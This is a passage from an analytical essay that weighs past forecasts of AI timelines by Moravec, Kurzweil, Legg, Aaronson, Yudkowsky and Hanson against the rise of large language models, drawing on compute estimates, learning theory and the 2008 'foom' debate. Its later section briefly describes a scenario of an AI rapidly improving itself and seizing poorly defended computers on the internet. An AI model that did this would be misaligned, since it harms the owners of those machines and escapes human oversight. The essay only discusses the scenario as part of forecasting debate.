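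That is a good reply to people who merely list differences between brains and computers, but it is much weaker evidence for a date, and the essay itself calls it weak. The graph covers one invention, the collection of engines is incomplete, and the figure for muscle comes from one species of bird. The choice of flight is also a problem because everyone already knew when aeroplanes were invented, although the author did guess that power-to-weight was the key variable before collecting the data. To find out whether hardware usually determines the decade in which an invention arrives, someone would have to examine many attempts to imitate nature, including those that had ample power and still failed.

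The essay's equivalent of bird muscle is a network the size of the brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so Moravec's later estimate gives 10^14 × 10^9 = 10^23 operations, within a factor of about three of the 3 × 10^23 that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. But Moravec's earlier estimate gives 10^22 and Kurzweil's gives 2 × 10^25. The true figure could easily fall within a range that spans a factor of 2,000, and someone who already knows the answer can choose the estimate that fits. The Biological Anchors report of 2020 took this way of estimating training computation much further.

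### Did the AI arrive with the hardware?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, reads Moravec's *Mind Children* as forecasting human-level AI in about 2010. He says Moravec was almost exactly right about the computers, and dates supercomputers of 10^13 operations per second to 2008. But Moravec noted that several existed by the early 2000s, and that Virginia Tech built one in 2004 by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. If Moravec meant 2010 as the date for AI, the forecast failed badly, since the hardware had been available for years and nothing like human-level AI had appeared.

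Moravec's forecast can be defended because it gave dates for hardware, not for intelligence. In his book, he expected $10 million supercomputers to reach this power before 2010, but $1,000 personal computers to reach it only by 2030. He also argued in 1998 that AI would have to wait for cheap computers, because nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less. On this defence, his prediction did not fail, but the case for using computing power to forecast AI is weaker. If AI can come years or decades after sufficient hardware, depending on who is willing to pay for it, the hardware date is not much help in predicting when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that the power needed depends on how much people know about building AI.

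Kurzweil overestimated the computing power that would be affordable by 2019, yet some of the language software he expected by then had arrived. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted that in 2019 an affordable computer would do 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with an iMac Pro, which could do about 1.1 × 10^13 in a version costing more than $10,000, and concludes that he was off by a factor of about 1,000. The gap would be smaller, but still large, for the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use.

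So the hardware came early for Moravec and late for Kurzweil, and its arrival didn't coincide with the AI in either case. Computing power may well explain why useful language models came in the 2020s and not the 1980s, but that is far less precise than a forecast of 2023.

### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil published long lists of predictions, so other people could check them. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) recruited nine volunteers to grade 172 predictions for 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book. Of their assessments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group of volunteers was harsher, with 30% of assessments "true" or "weakly true" and 57% "false" or "weakly false".

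IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil reviewed 108 of his predictions and considered 89 "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct", for a total of 94%. In a different count, he claimed that 127 of 147, or 86%, were correct. The programmer Dan Luu checked the Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's supporters had cited for the 86% figure and found that 7% of its predictions were accurate.

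His predictions for 2019 did worse than those for 2009. Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 of them, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results: 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% impossible to decide, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The five that every grader called false all concerned virtual presence or touch, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images realistic enough to be mistaken for someone in the room.

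Part of the spread between 7% and 94% comes from how graders treat vague wording and whether they count a sentence with two claims once or twice. The scores also have no obvious baseline. Armstrong thought that even 30% was well above chance for predictions this specific, and called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator" with very poor judgement of his own accuracy.

Luu's criticism of the method is more useful here than his score. Kurzweil assumed exponential growth almost everywhere, including in human lifespans. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. Luu puts the actual annual gain at about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. The method Kurzweil used to predict cheap brain-scale computing also led him to predict that ageing would stop being a practical limit on life.

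Luu argues that, even for computers, Kurzweil looked only at the shape of the curve. Chip engineers at the time widely expected shrinking transistors to soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and undergraduate courses explained why.

Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, saw these weaknesses but leaned more towards Kurzweil's side over time. In a comment on Aaronson's *On being wrong about AI*, he returned to a conflict about Kurzweil's predictions that he had first described ten years earlier. Some seemed wildly optimistic to him, and based on little more than the idea that one thing will follow an exponential curve because others have. But many had come true, "certainly better than my predictions".

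Norvig and the graders can both be right, because Norvig compared Kurzweil's record with his own, while the graders compared it with the facts. A forecaster who is wrong half the time may still do better than experts who expected little to change. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who admits that he did not foresee the current boom, names Kurzweil as one of the few who did. At the time, though, Aaronson found predictions such as a Singularity around 2045 so absurdly precise that he could not believe a sound method lay behind them. The gradings give his doubts some support, since a reader in 2008 had no good way to tell which of Kurzweil's predictions to believe.

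### What they expected of language and learning

Moravec came close to describing how companies now produce language models. In 1998 he observed that hand-written programs work best on slow computers, but that learning takes over as machines get faster, because a program then has too many settings for people to adjust. His examples included readers of printed text and Sphinx II, a speech recognizer that learned from hundreds of hours of recordings. He pointed out that such programs take months or years to train, yet each customer's copy is "born" fully educated. He expected robot makers to likewise process large training sets on factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those in the robots, and copy the results into every machine.

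If the robot ran at 10^14 operations per second, the factory computer would run at 10^17. Three months of training at that speed would total about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than three times the number used to train GPT-3. Moravec did not do this calculation, and the choice of three months is arbitrary. A full year would give about four times as many operations.

But Moravec was thinking about robots. He rated machines by the animals they matched, equating a self-driving van from the 1990s with a housefly and a 2004 vehicle with a guppy. That scale can't measure the ability to write essays.

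His remark about copies also undermines his argument, in the same paper, that nobody would devote an expensive computer to AI. If one round of training can serve millions of users, a $20 million machine is easy to justify, but he did not connect the two points.

Kurzweil wrote the most about language. For 2019 he predicted speech recognition, live captions for deaf people and translation software that people would use in ordinary conversation. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted in 2020 that these had come true only in the previous few years, and doubted that anyone could have predicted them in 1999 by extending trends in n-gram translation and speech recognition. Kurzweil also expected neural networks to be widely used, an unfashionable opinion. But he paired them with genetic algorithms, which improve a design by imitating evolution, and expected brain scans to guide the networks' design.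 He did not predict that training a network on ordinary text would be enough.

Legg's post doesn't discuss language, but it is the best of the three on method. He guessed that within ten years, deep belief networks (the layered networks Hinton introduced in 2006) and several related techniques would produce generative models powerful enough to do the work of the brain's cortex in an AGI. Generative models, which include large language models, learn to produce data like their training data. Legg had in mind a model of perception and action, working with a system that learns from reward.

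At the end of 2011 he added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. By the end of 2019, separate systems could do each of these things. In 2022 DeepMind released Gato, a single transformer that handled text and images, played games and controlled a robot arm.

### How the three forecasters score

| Forecaster | Date | Capability | Method | Scale |
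|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988–98 | Pass on supercomputers; fail on AI if he meant 2010 | Fail: robots that match one animal after another | Partial pass: learning from large training sets, no design | No mark: power to run a brain, not to train a model |
| Kurzweil, 1999–2005 | Pass on some language software by 2019; Turing test due by 2029 | Partial pass: speech, translation and conversation, among many failures | Right family, wrong design: neural networks based on brain scans and evolution | No mark for training; affordable hardware about 1,000 times short in 2019 |
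| Legg, 2009–11 | Open: 2018 to 2036 for human-level AGI | Partial pass: basic language as one of several learned abilities | Right family, wrong design: deep generative networks | No mark for training; supercomputer speed nearly right |

The hardware entries are the most solid because the forecasters gave figures that could have turned out wrong, as Kurzweil's did. Their dates for AI deserve less credit, since people remember these three forecasters partly because their dates now look good. They also did not work independently, as Legg's post discusses Kurzweil's claims about the growth of computing.

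Legg has not changed his date. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gives even odds that by 2028 an artificial agent will do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, and he expects AI that covers the full range of human cognition three to six years after that.

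## The case that nobody could have forecast it

In 2023 critics circulated a 2009 recording in which Scott Aaronson said that superhuman AI might be thousands of years away. In his reply, the post *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson accepts that he was wrong but argues that nobody then had a sound way of getting it right. If so, Kurzweil and Legg were lucky with the dates they gave, and a better forecaster would not have given one.

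### The guess of 2009

Aaronson made his guess in a video conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who expected AI to improve itself until it far surpassed people. They agreed that physics allows such machines. Yudkowsky expected them within one to ten decades, probably towards the lower end, but Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable because the field had made so little progress in fifty years. In the 1960s, as the story goes, researchers considered computer vision a summer project for an undergraduate, when they were trying to match what evolution had taken a billion years to produce.

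Aaronson meant the figure of a few thousand years loosely, as a way of saying "my uncertainty is in the exponent", so the wait could be hundreds of years or tens of thousands. Yudkowsky objected that a few thousand years was several times as long as the whole history of science since Galileo. He suggested that Aaronson was turning his sense of how hard the problem was into an equally impressive number of years, and Aaronson agreed that this was basically right.

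Aaronson made a more careful argument in an earlier post, *The Singularity Is Far*. Computer scientists can often state a problem exactly and still have no idea how to solve it, so they learn to work on easier questions first and to avoid estimating how long the hard one will take. Even the greatest mathematicians could say little about how far away a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was. This uncertainty is a good reason to refuse to give a date, but not to favour a late date over an early one. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far off. Powered flight and atomic energy, he wrote, had looked fifty years away or impossible both a century before they were achieved and five years before.

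### Aaronson's defence

Aaronson's central claim in his 2023 post is that, even in hindsight, "I don't know of any principle by which I should've predicted what happened." Researchers still cannot explain deep learning well enough to say which abilities will appear at which scale, so a forecaster in 2008 would have needed a theory that nobody has today. Aaronson adds that Yudkowsky, who did expect AI fairly soon, thought it would come from a revolutionary insight rather than from larger neural networks. Aaronson compares the people who did predict what happened to those who got rich by buying Bitcoin in 2010, who often seem less like far-sighted geniuses than like people who believe in whatever new thing comes along.

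But people can forecast a trend without being able to explain it. They extrapolated the falling price of computing for decades without a theory that guaranteed it would keep falling, and Och's curve for translation was a similar trend. Aaronson's defence works only if there was also no trend worth extrapolating. He does say this about human-level AI, but a program that converses is a less ambitious goal.

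One of his own memories weakens the defence. In 2014, when a simple chatbot called "Eugene Goostman" was attracting attention, he thought that someone could build a far better one by training it on all the text on the Internet. He wondered why the experts were not already trying this and assumed they had a good reason. He had identified the right capability and the right source of data three years before the transformer. However, he described the idea in 2023, so it does not count as a forecast, and hindsight may have sharpened his memory. The idea also came six years after 2008 and two years after AlexNet.

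Aaronson asked his readers whether in 2010 they had foreseen the AI boom. Ernie Davis replied that he had not, nor had he in 2016 or 2019. Gary Drescher, who in the 1980s had tried to build a program that learned as an infant does, listed four routes to AI that he used to find plausible: copying the brain, building an artificial infant, entering human knowledge by hand, and simulating natural selection. In hindsight he sees large language models as a hybrid of the artificial infant and hand-entered knowledge, because people had already written down the knowledge in ordinary language and the network only had to learn from it. Someone could have combined those two routes in 2008, but Drescher's list gave no reason to prefer that combination to any other.

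### What learning theory seemed to rule out

Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, replied that in 2010 he and his colleagues thought they understood learning theory reasonably well, and that the theory suggested such progress "should have been impossible with any methods in the foreseeable future". He added that radically new methods might have taken 100 or even 1,000 years. He thought people had greatly overestimated both their understanding of statistical learning and the complexity of human intelligence.

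Belkin's claim that the accepted principles pointed away from the outcome is stronger than Aaronson's claim that no principle pointed to it. Belkin does not say which part of the theory he means, but one well-known expectation was that a model with far more adjustable weights than training examples should do badly on new data, and that expectation failed.

Suppose ten measurements lie roughly along a straight line. A straight line has two adjustable numbers and will miss most of the points slightly. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point, but it overfits, which means it swings wildly between the points and predicts an eleventh measurement badly.

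Theorists turned this into a guarantee. Leaving out constants and slowly growing terms, it reads:

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √(h ÷ n)

Here n is the number of training examples and h measures how flexible the model is, which for simple models is roughly the number of weights. With 100 weights and 10,000 examples, the last term is √0.01, or 0.1, so the model's error rate should be at most about 10 percentage points higher on new data than in training. With 10,000 weights and the same number of examples, the term is 1, and the guarantee is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

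Deep networks went far past this limit and worked anyway. AlexNet had about 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million images. Error on new data can rise as a model approaches the size at which it can fit every training example, then fall again as the model grows larger. Belkin and his colleagues later named this pattern "double descent."

But the theory was weaker evidence against large language models than Belkin's comment suggests. Its guarantee could become worthless for a large network without implying that the network would fail, and there was already reason for doubt in 2006, when Hinton's digit-reading network did very well with 1.7 million weights and only 60,000 training images. Language models also have an unusual amount of data, because every word of ordinary text is a training example. The translation researchers of 2005 had over a trillion words. Someone who insisted on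 100 words for every weight could still have justified a network with 10 billion weights, more than OpenAI's GPT-2 had in 2019. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, more than one for each of its 175 billion weights. These comparisons are generous, because the theory assumes independent examples and neighbouring words are not independent. Still, they suggest that the theory did not rule out a very large language model in 2008. Researchers lacked the computing power to train one and a reason to think that low perplexity would bring other abilities.

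### Yudkowsky's three factors

Yudkowsky's argument would hold even if the theory had been correct. He set it out in 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, written mostly as invented conversations with forecasters from Moravec onwards. It concerns the date of human-level AI, which he says depends on three things:

1. the computing power available in each year
2. how much people know in each year about algorithms and cognition
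3. how much computing power it takes to build the AI at each level of knowledge

AI becomes possible in the first year t in which the available computing power, C(t), reaches the power required, R(K(t)), which depends on the state of knowledge, K(t). As knowledge accumulates, R falls while C rises, so the two lines should cross at some point. That is enough to predict that AI will arrive eventually, but predicting the year requires the position of both lines, and only C has been charted. Nobody has a good measure of K, and almost nothing is known about R. Yudkowsky compares forecasters who study the price of chips to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

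Moravec's calculation puts the brain's computing power in place of R. Yudkowsky thinks this is no stronger than a forecast based on electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expected AI to arrive when computers could draw 20 watts. That comparison looks silly because we know that computers and brains use energy differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that the comparison of computing power looks better only because we don't know the details.

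A modest error in R, like the one in Moravec's tenfold revision, hardly moves the date because computing power grows so fast, but the error could be far larger. Around 2006 someone estimated that all the brains in our evolutionary history had performed some 10^43 operations, and Yudkowsky recalls people using this as a forecast of what AI would need. That is 10^20 times the number of operations one brain would perform in thirty years at Moravec's later estimate. Closing the gap would take about 66 doublings of computing power, or 66 years at one doubling a year and 133 years at one every two years. A forecaster in 2008 with no view on which figure was more accurate could not have given a useful date.

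Yudkowsky also describes how little was known about turning computing power into results. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions of how its customers would rate films. The winning submission in 2007 averaged 107 models from about half a dozen families. An engineer today would ask why the team did not train one larger model, but at the time wider networks helped little and deeper ones did not work. His description is fair for neural networks of that period, but Och's curve shows that it was less true of translation.

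In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Carl Shulman defended forecasting AI from hardware trends. The computing power used for AI has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of people working on it by only a few, so he would use both but give computing power more weight. Mark Xu added that each algorithm improves with computing power only within a certain range and that new algorithms extend the range, so progress can look like a smooth effect of hardware if researchers keep finding new ones. Vanessa Kosoy doubted that the relationship between computing power and performance would hold across very different algorithms, and asked whether a chatbot like ELIZA, a 1960s program, could rival GPT-3 at any size.

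Paul Christiano compared modern chess programs with Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995. Modern algorithms could have won that event with about a fiftieth of the computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the winner's costs by a factor of well over 1,000, so hardware contributed more by the 1995 standard. But algorithms mattered more by the 2015 standard, because those of 1995 could not realistically have reached it on any amount of hardware. A forecaster looks ahead from the earlier date, so the second comparison applies, which favours Yudkowsky.

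### What ignorance implies

Even if the date was so uncertain, a forecaster in 2008 still had to act as though it was near or far. Aaronson now thinks he went wrong here, because he asked people who predicted dramatic change to prove their case but asked for no proof from people who predicted little change. He concludes that ignorance never justifies assuming, in practice, that everything will stay basically the same.

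Suppose he had really spread his uncertainty evenly over the exponent, from ten years to ten thousand. The ranges from 10 to 100 years, from 100 to 1,000 and from 1,000 to 10,000 would each get a third of the probability, so he would have given AI a one-in-three chance of arriving within a century. Instead he started at hundreds of years, a confident lower limit for which he had little evidence.

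In the 2009 conversation Yudkowsky mentioned a related rule, under which someone with no other information expects a search to last about as long again as it already has. The field was 53 years old, so the chance of waiting at least t more years is 53 ÷ (53 + t). This gives a 20% chance of success by 2022 and a 1% chance of waiting more than 5,000 years. Yudkowsky saw that the rule was defective, because if AI took another fifty years, the rule would predict a further century of waiting two days before AI arrived. It would also give the same answer for any other 53-year-old research goal. But it shows that a person who knew nothing about the timing had no grounds for ruling out the next two decades.

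One commenter, Alex K, defended the old guess by arguing that any particular thing is much more likely to stay the same than to change radically. That is true, and it is consistent with giving radical change a 20% probability, since no radical change is still the most likely outcome. Aaronson's revised view is similar. He told another commenter that he still has "lots of uncertainty in the exponent", but should have treated dramatic progress within a decade or two as a strong possibility and thought through what would follow.

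### Setting a limit on the date

An estimate too uncertain to give a date can still limit it. In 2021 Yudkowsky mainly criticized Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report for Open Philanthropy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, her report gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended it in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He argued that if a very wasteful method would produce AI given enough computing power, then by the time that much power is affordable, someone will have built AI this way or found a cheaper method. The date for the wasteful method is therefore a rough upper limit, even if nobody knows which method will succeed.

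Yudkowsky answered that this assumes the wasteful method works at all. He thought it probably would not, and guessed that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would be only about as good as GPT-4, which did not yet exist. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design probably would work. Models have since gone well beyond GPT-4, but developers also changed how they train them, so the guess about the unchanged design is hard to judge. Yudkowsky had also called Cotra's dates both uninformative and too late, and he admitted that there was "some justice" in the complaint that he should choose between the two. He settled on saying that the method reveals very little, and that he had separate reasons for thinking the dates too late.

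The argument for a limit can be applied to 2008. There was some reason to think simulated evolution could work, because evolution had already produced brains once. The fastest supercomputer performed about 10^15 operations per second, or 3 × 10^22 in a year. If speeds kept rising a thousandfold every twelve years, roughly the pace Legg expected, a machine could perform the estimated 10^43 operations in a year by about 2090. This limit is soft, because it assumes eighty more years of growth and the 10^43 figure leaves out the animals' environment. It is still much earlier than Aaronson's few thousand years. Anyone could have worked it out at the time, but they could not have used it to tell whether to expect ChatGPT in 2022 or in 2070.

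Karnofsky also thinks Moravec did well by a reasonable standard. Most people in 1988 thought AI was nowhere close, and Karnofsky finds a forecast of 2010 to 2020 impressive by comparison. But he says this because he expected transformative AI in about 2060, so he is judging one forecast by another. It also isn't clear that Moravec forecast 2010 to 2020, since Daniel Kokotajlo pointed to passages in *Mind Children* that suggest human-level machines in about 2028.

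### From "few did" to "nobody could"

Few people forecast anything like large language models, but that is weak evidence that nobody could have. Davis's answer shows that he did not foresee the boom even at the end of 2019, when GPT-2 was public and could write coherent paragraphs. Since he missed it despite that evidence, we can infer little about how much evidence there was in 2010 from his missing it then too.

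Yudkowsky wrote that nobody could have predicted the move to training large networks, except perhaps a handful of leading neural-network researchers who knew a few years ahead of everyone else where their field was going. Such people are hard to identify afterwards. A commenter on Aaronson's post, Alok G, says that he had foreseen the boom by about 2012 and believes he would have invented attention given the opportunity. He may be right, but without a record from the time, nobody can check whether he remembers correctly.

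Nobody in 2008 could have justified being sure that a conversational program would exist by 2022, and the three-factor argument is a good explanation of why. But giving it a chance of one in ten or one in five would have needed much less evidence, and a probability like that is useful for planning.

Aaronson also suggests that fear of ridicule can keep people silent, whatever the evidence. Anyone who names a specific radical change and says that the conditions for it are in place can expect ridicule from people who cite the whole existing order as proof that it won't happen. Some people who thought large language models possible may have kept it to themselves, as he did with his chatbot in 2014.

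## What the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008 got right and wrong

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, did take definite positions in public. In November and December 2008 they argued about the future of AI in a long series of blog posts, and they debated it again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a transcript and some later essays in more than 700 pages. Each had a model of how AI progress works, so they disagreed about much more than dates.

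In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn reviewed the claims in the book that later events had tested. For each claim, 1a3orn asked how much the outcome would have surprised a believer in either view. 1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, though commenters disputed several of the verdicts.

### Two models of progress

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated a scenario Yudkowsky called "foom", in which an AI improves its own design and within weeks or hours becomes far more capable than anything else in the world. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%. That question is still open, but to argue about it, both had to explain where improvements in AI come from, and their explanations also apply to ordinary research.

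Hanson argued from the economics of growth. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use each tool to build better tools, much as Yudkowsky expected an AI to do, and he understood the future of computing long before most people. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. In 2010 he compared minds to cities. He said cities work well because people have got many details right, and that nobody could redesign them from a single theory.

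Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended mainly on architecture, the basic design of a mind, and that a few deep insights would supply the right one. According to 1a3orn, he estimated that it would take about ten insights, and elsewhere suggested that one or two might be enough. Part of his evidence was that people and chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA and have similar brain anatomy, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. A modest change in design therefore seemed to have made an enormous difference to intelligence.

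Yudkowsky illustrated the value of insight with chess. Deep Blue searched through possible moves by brute force, while Kasparov knew regularities that let him ignore most of them. Yudkowsky wrote that with a stupid algorithm, multiplying the computing power by several powers of ten gives only a linear gain in performance. Och's curve for machine translation was similar, rising steadily with each doubling. Someone who agreed with Hanson could have seen that curve as a reason to collect more text, while someone who agreed with Yudkowsky would more likely have seen a method that lacked insight.

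### Cyc and ordinary text

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give computers common sense by entering facts by hand. Cyc's staff write each fact in logical form, such as a "works-as" relation between Bob and "engineer", and a program draws conclusions from long chains of these facts. Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, a program that looked for new rules of thumb but tended to stop finding them. He concluded that AIs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge. Hanson found this reasonable, and wrote that if knowledge was nearly as important as Lenat thought, "I'd expect serious AI attempts to import Cyc's knowledge".

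Yudkowsky wrote that he would not fear Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of a moon. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but he thought Cyc could do only a little arithmetic and logic, because its entries meant something only to the people who read them. Hanson replied that replacing every word a person speaks or hears with a random symbol would also destroy that person's ability to converse.

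1a3orn considers Yudkowsky obviously right about Cyc, since developers of language models don't need its database. Hanson acknowledged in 2011 that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong format. 1a3orn's best arguments for the other side are that Cyc still has customers and that people can audit its conclusions in a way they can't audit a neural network's.

But Yudkowsky's argument, if taken literally, also counts against learning from text alone. GPT-3 receives text as numbers that stand for pieces of words, and nobody tells it what the numbers mean. A commenter on Hanson's post offered an answer from code-breaking, where a long enough coded message has only one sensible reading. "The cat is on the mat", with every name replaced by a symbol, could equally mean that the dog is under the sofa. But statements about the shape of a cat's pupils would rule out the dog, and a large enough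 set of statements might leave only one interpretation. The commenter was defending Cyc, but the argument applies much better to a model trained on hundreds of billions of words.

Hanson came closest to a forecast about language models in the same comments, but he got it wrong. He expected programs that could work with Cyc to arrive long before any that could understand ordinary human writing, because Cyc's entries were more regularly structured. One reader pointed out that Google had already copied the web and scanned a substantial share of all published books, yet showed little interest in Cyc. Another asked whether Hanson's opponents imagined an AI that would skip the curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web, which is roughly what the developers of large language models later did.

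### Emulation or AI

Hanson expected whole brain emulation to arrive before hand-coded AI. He accepted the opinion of most older AI researchers that AI was many decades away, and he thought trends put emulation about two to six decades away. Yudkowsky thought AI would come first. 1a3orn sides with Yudkowsky, because AI has advanced a great deal and emulation seems as distant as it did in 2008, but gives him only a little credit because both men were very unsure about timing. Hanson's range for emulation runs from 2028 to 2068, so he could still be right about emulation and wrong only about how slowly AI would progress.

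### Shared designs and shared improvements

In 2008 every AI project seemed to have its own architecture. Yudkowsky, whom 1a3orn quotes, inferred that AIs would find it very hard to exchange what they had learned. He argued that even two AIs with the same design would form their own concepts of an apple, and their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson answered that almost every new technology starts in "a dizzying variety of styles" and then converges on one that later seems obvious. He cited steam-powered cars and pneumatic tube mail as designs that had failed to catch on.

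1a3orn calls Hanson the clear winner. Researchers have converged on neural networks and, largely, on the transformer. They also reuse what networks have learned. They build on the internal representations of BERT, a 2018 Google language model, for other tasks, and they can combine two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights.

The second half of that verdict is weaker than the first. One commenter thought Yudkowsky was right on this claim, because two separately trained language models can practically exchange knowledge only by training one on the other's output. Others cited experiments in which researchers averaged the weights of language models, but this generally requires models with a common starting point. Another commenter thought that developers mostly discard the old model and retrain from scratch, which should surprise someone who, like Hanson, expected knowledge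 to accumulate. Hanson was plainly right about the narrower claim that designs would converge, but he did not say which design would win and could not have worked that out from economics.

Yudkowsky also expected improvements to one AI to be of little use to another. 1a3orn thinks he was clearly wrong, since a better transformer would help with speech, images and text. A possible defence is that he was writing about an AI that rewrites its own code, and made his most confident claim only for a world where all projects had incompatible designs, though that condition was not met. By 2011 he had noticed that chess programs benefited from shared techniques, but he kept his overall position.

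These two points in Hanson's favor largely overlap, because improvements spread easily once everyone uses similar designs. Counting them separately overstates his lead.

### Algorithms or computing power

In December 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that an ordinary desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a person's. He called this "a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it". He thought evolution had not designed the brain especially well, and he was struck by how slow neurons are. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, while a processor of that time completed two billion steps a second, 20 million times as many. He suspected that the brain's huge number of parallel connections mostly made up for this slowness.

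A 2008 desktop processor performed roughly 5 × 10^10 operations per second, so it would have needed about 200,000 years to train GPT-3. This does not directly refute Yudkowsky, who was talking about running a well-designed mind, not training a network. But people who believed him would have had little reason to watch the cost of large computers.

Hanson wrote less about computing power, and he made his best statement on it after the 2011 debate, when he had seen Watson win. 1a3orn quotes him as writing that AI succeeds "when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously". He added that the abilities of future superintelligences would come "mainly from vast mental content and computational resources". He wrote this a year before AlexNet, so it counts as a forecast, though not one from 2008.

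On this claim, 1a3orn judges Hanson right and Yudkowsky "quite wrong" about perhaps the central trend of the following years. AlexNet's inventors gained most from using graphics processors, which let them train a much larger network. According to 1a3orn, the computing power researchers used for training runs doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020. That is sixteen doublings, or an increase of about 65,000 times.

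Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied the value of more computing power. He had described an AI that speeds up its own improvement by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet. Much later he attributed the field's dependence on huge computers to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers". That may be true, but it is very hard to test, because nobody can rule out that a cleverer method was available.

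Another defence relies on the difference between training a model and running it. A commenter pointed out that a laptop can run a fairly good language model, which suggests that thinking takes little computing power once someone has found the right weights. 1a3orn replied that the models small enough for a laptop are much worse than the leading ones, and that a mind that can't learn is not what Yudkowsky described.

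### Sending chips or papers back to 2008

In the most interesting objection, a commenter imagined sending a large shipment of H100s, the NVIDIA chips that AI companies were struggling to get in 2023, back to 2008 with everything needed to run them. The commenter thought that researchers might eventually have invented the transformer, but would still have taken many years to reach GPT-3. In the commenter's view, they would have got further, and sooner, on their existing hardware if they had received the 2017 transformer paper and some other recent research instead of the chips.

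The commenter guessed that with the full recipe for a model like GPT-J, an openly available transformer with six billion weights, people in 2008 could have built a working one within a year. Its developers trained it on about 400 billion tokens. At the usual six operations per weight for each token, the training required about 1.4 × 10^22 operations, which would have taken the fastest supercomputer of 2008 about half a year at full speed. A thousand of the PCs that Legg described in 2009, each with two graphics cards, would have needed about 17 days. In practice, either system would have taken several times longer, partly because the cards had so little memory that engineers would have had to split the network across many of them. The guess is therefore optimistic but not absurd for a model of GPT-J's size, though GPT-3 would have taken the same supercomputer ten years even at full speed.

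The chips would have been very useful too. One H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, as many as that supercomputer, although with less precise arithmetic. At full speed, it would take about five seconds to repeat the training that took Bengio and his colleagues three weeks. Researchers who can run thousands of experiments in the time one used to take are likely to find better designs. In reply to the commenter, 1a3orn noted that AlexNet's inventors had not invented any of its main components, and asked what important result anyone had achieved without a lot of computing power. But 1a3orn admitted to probably preferring the paper.

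The comparison is somewhat biased against the chips, because people in 2008 who received the paper and the later recipes would get more than an algorithm. They would also learn that the method works and is worth a great deal of money. Without that knowledge, no one would have reserved the world's fastest computer for half a year to predict the next word of web pages. The thought experiment therefore shows more about how valuable a justified forecast would have been than about whether algorithms or hardware mattered more. Measurements of the transformer's contribution are better evidence on the latter question.

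### The value of what people have written

Hanson thought people are powerful mainly because they have accumulated so much knowledge and so many skills and institutions. He argued in 2011 that ordinary people would outcompete a group of humans with improved brains who lived alone in a forest. Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson, because other animals had been around for much longer and never accumulated anything comparable. He thought an AI with the right architecture could do without much of what people had learned.

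He later said that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, supported his view. It learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and surpassed centuries of human expertise in three days. Hanson considered this very weak evidence, because his view had always been compatible with narrow tools improving quickly without human content. 1a3orn adds that DeepMind's program for *StarCraft II*, a video game with hidden information and far more varied situations, needed human games to get started.

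Language models are better evidence because they are much more general, and their developers train them on a significant fraction of everything people have written. 1a3orn notes that the paper on PaLM 2, a Google language model, lists more people for work on data (18) than for work on architecture. Even so, 1a3orn does not name a winner, and gives Hanson only a slight advantage if language models turn out to matter more for general intelligence than AlphaGo Zero does. One commenter would have judged Hanson right on this claim, because the AI systems that people were excited about in 2023 relied so heavily on imitating human experts.

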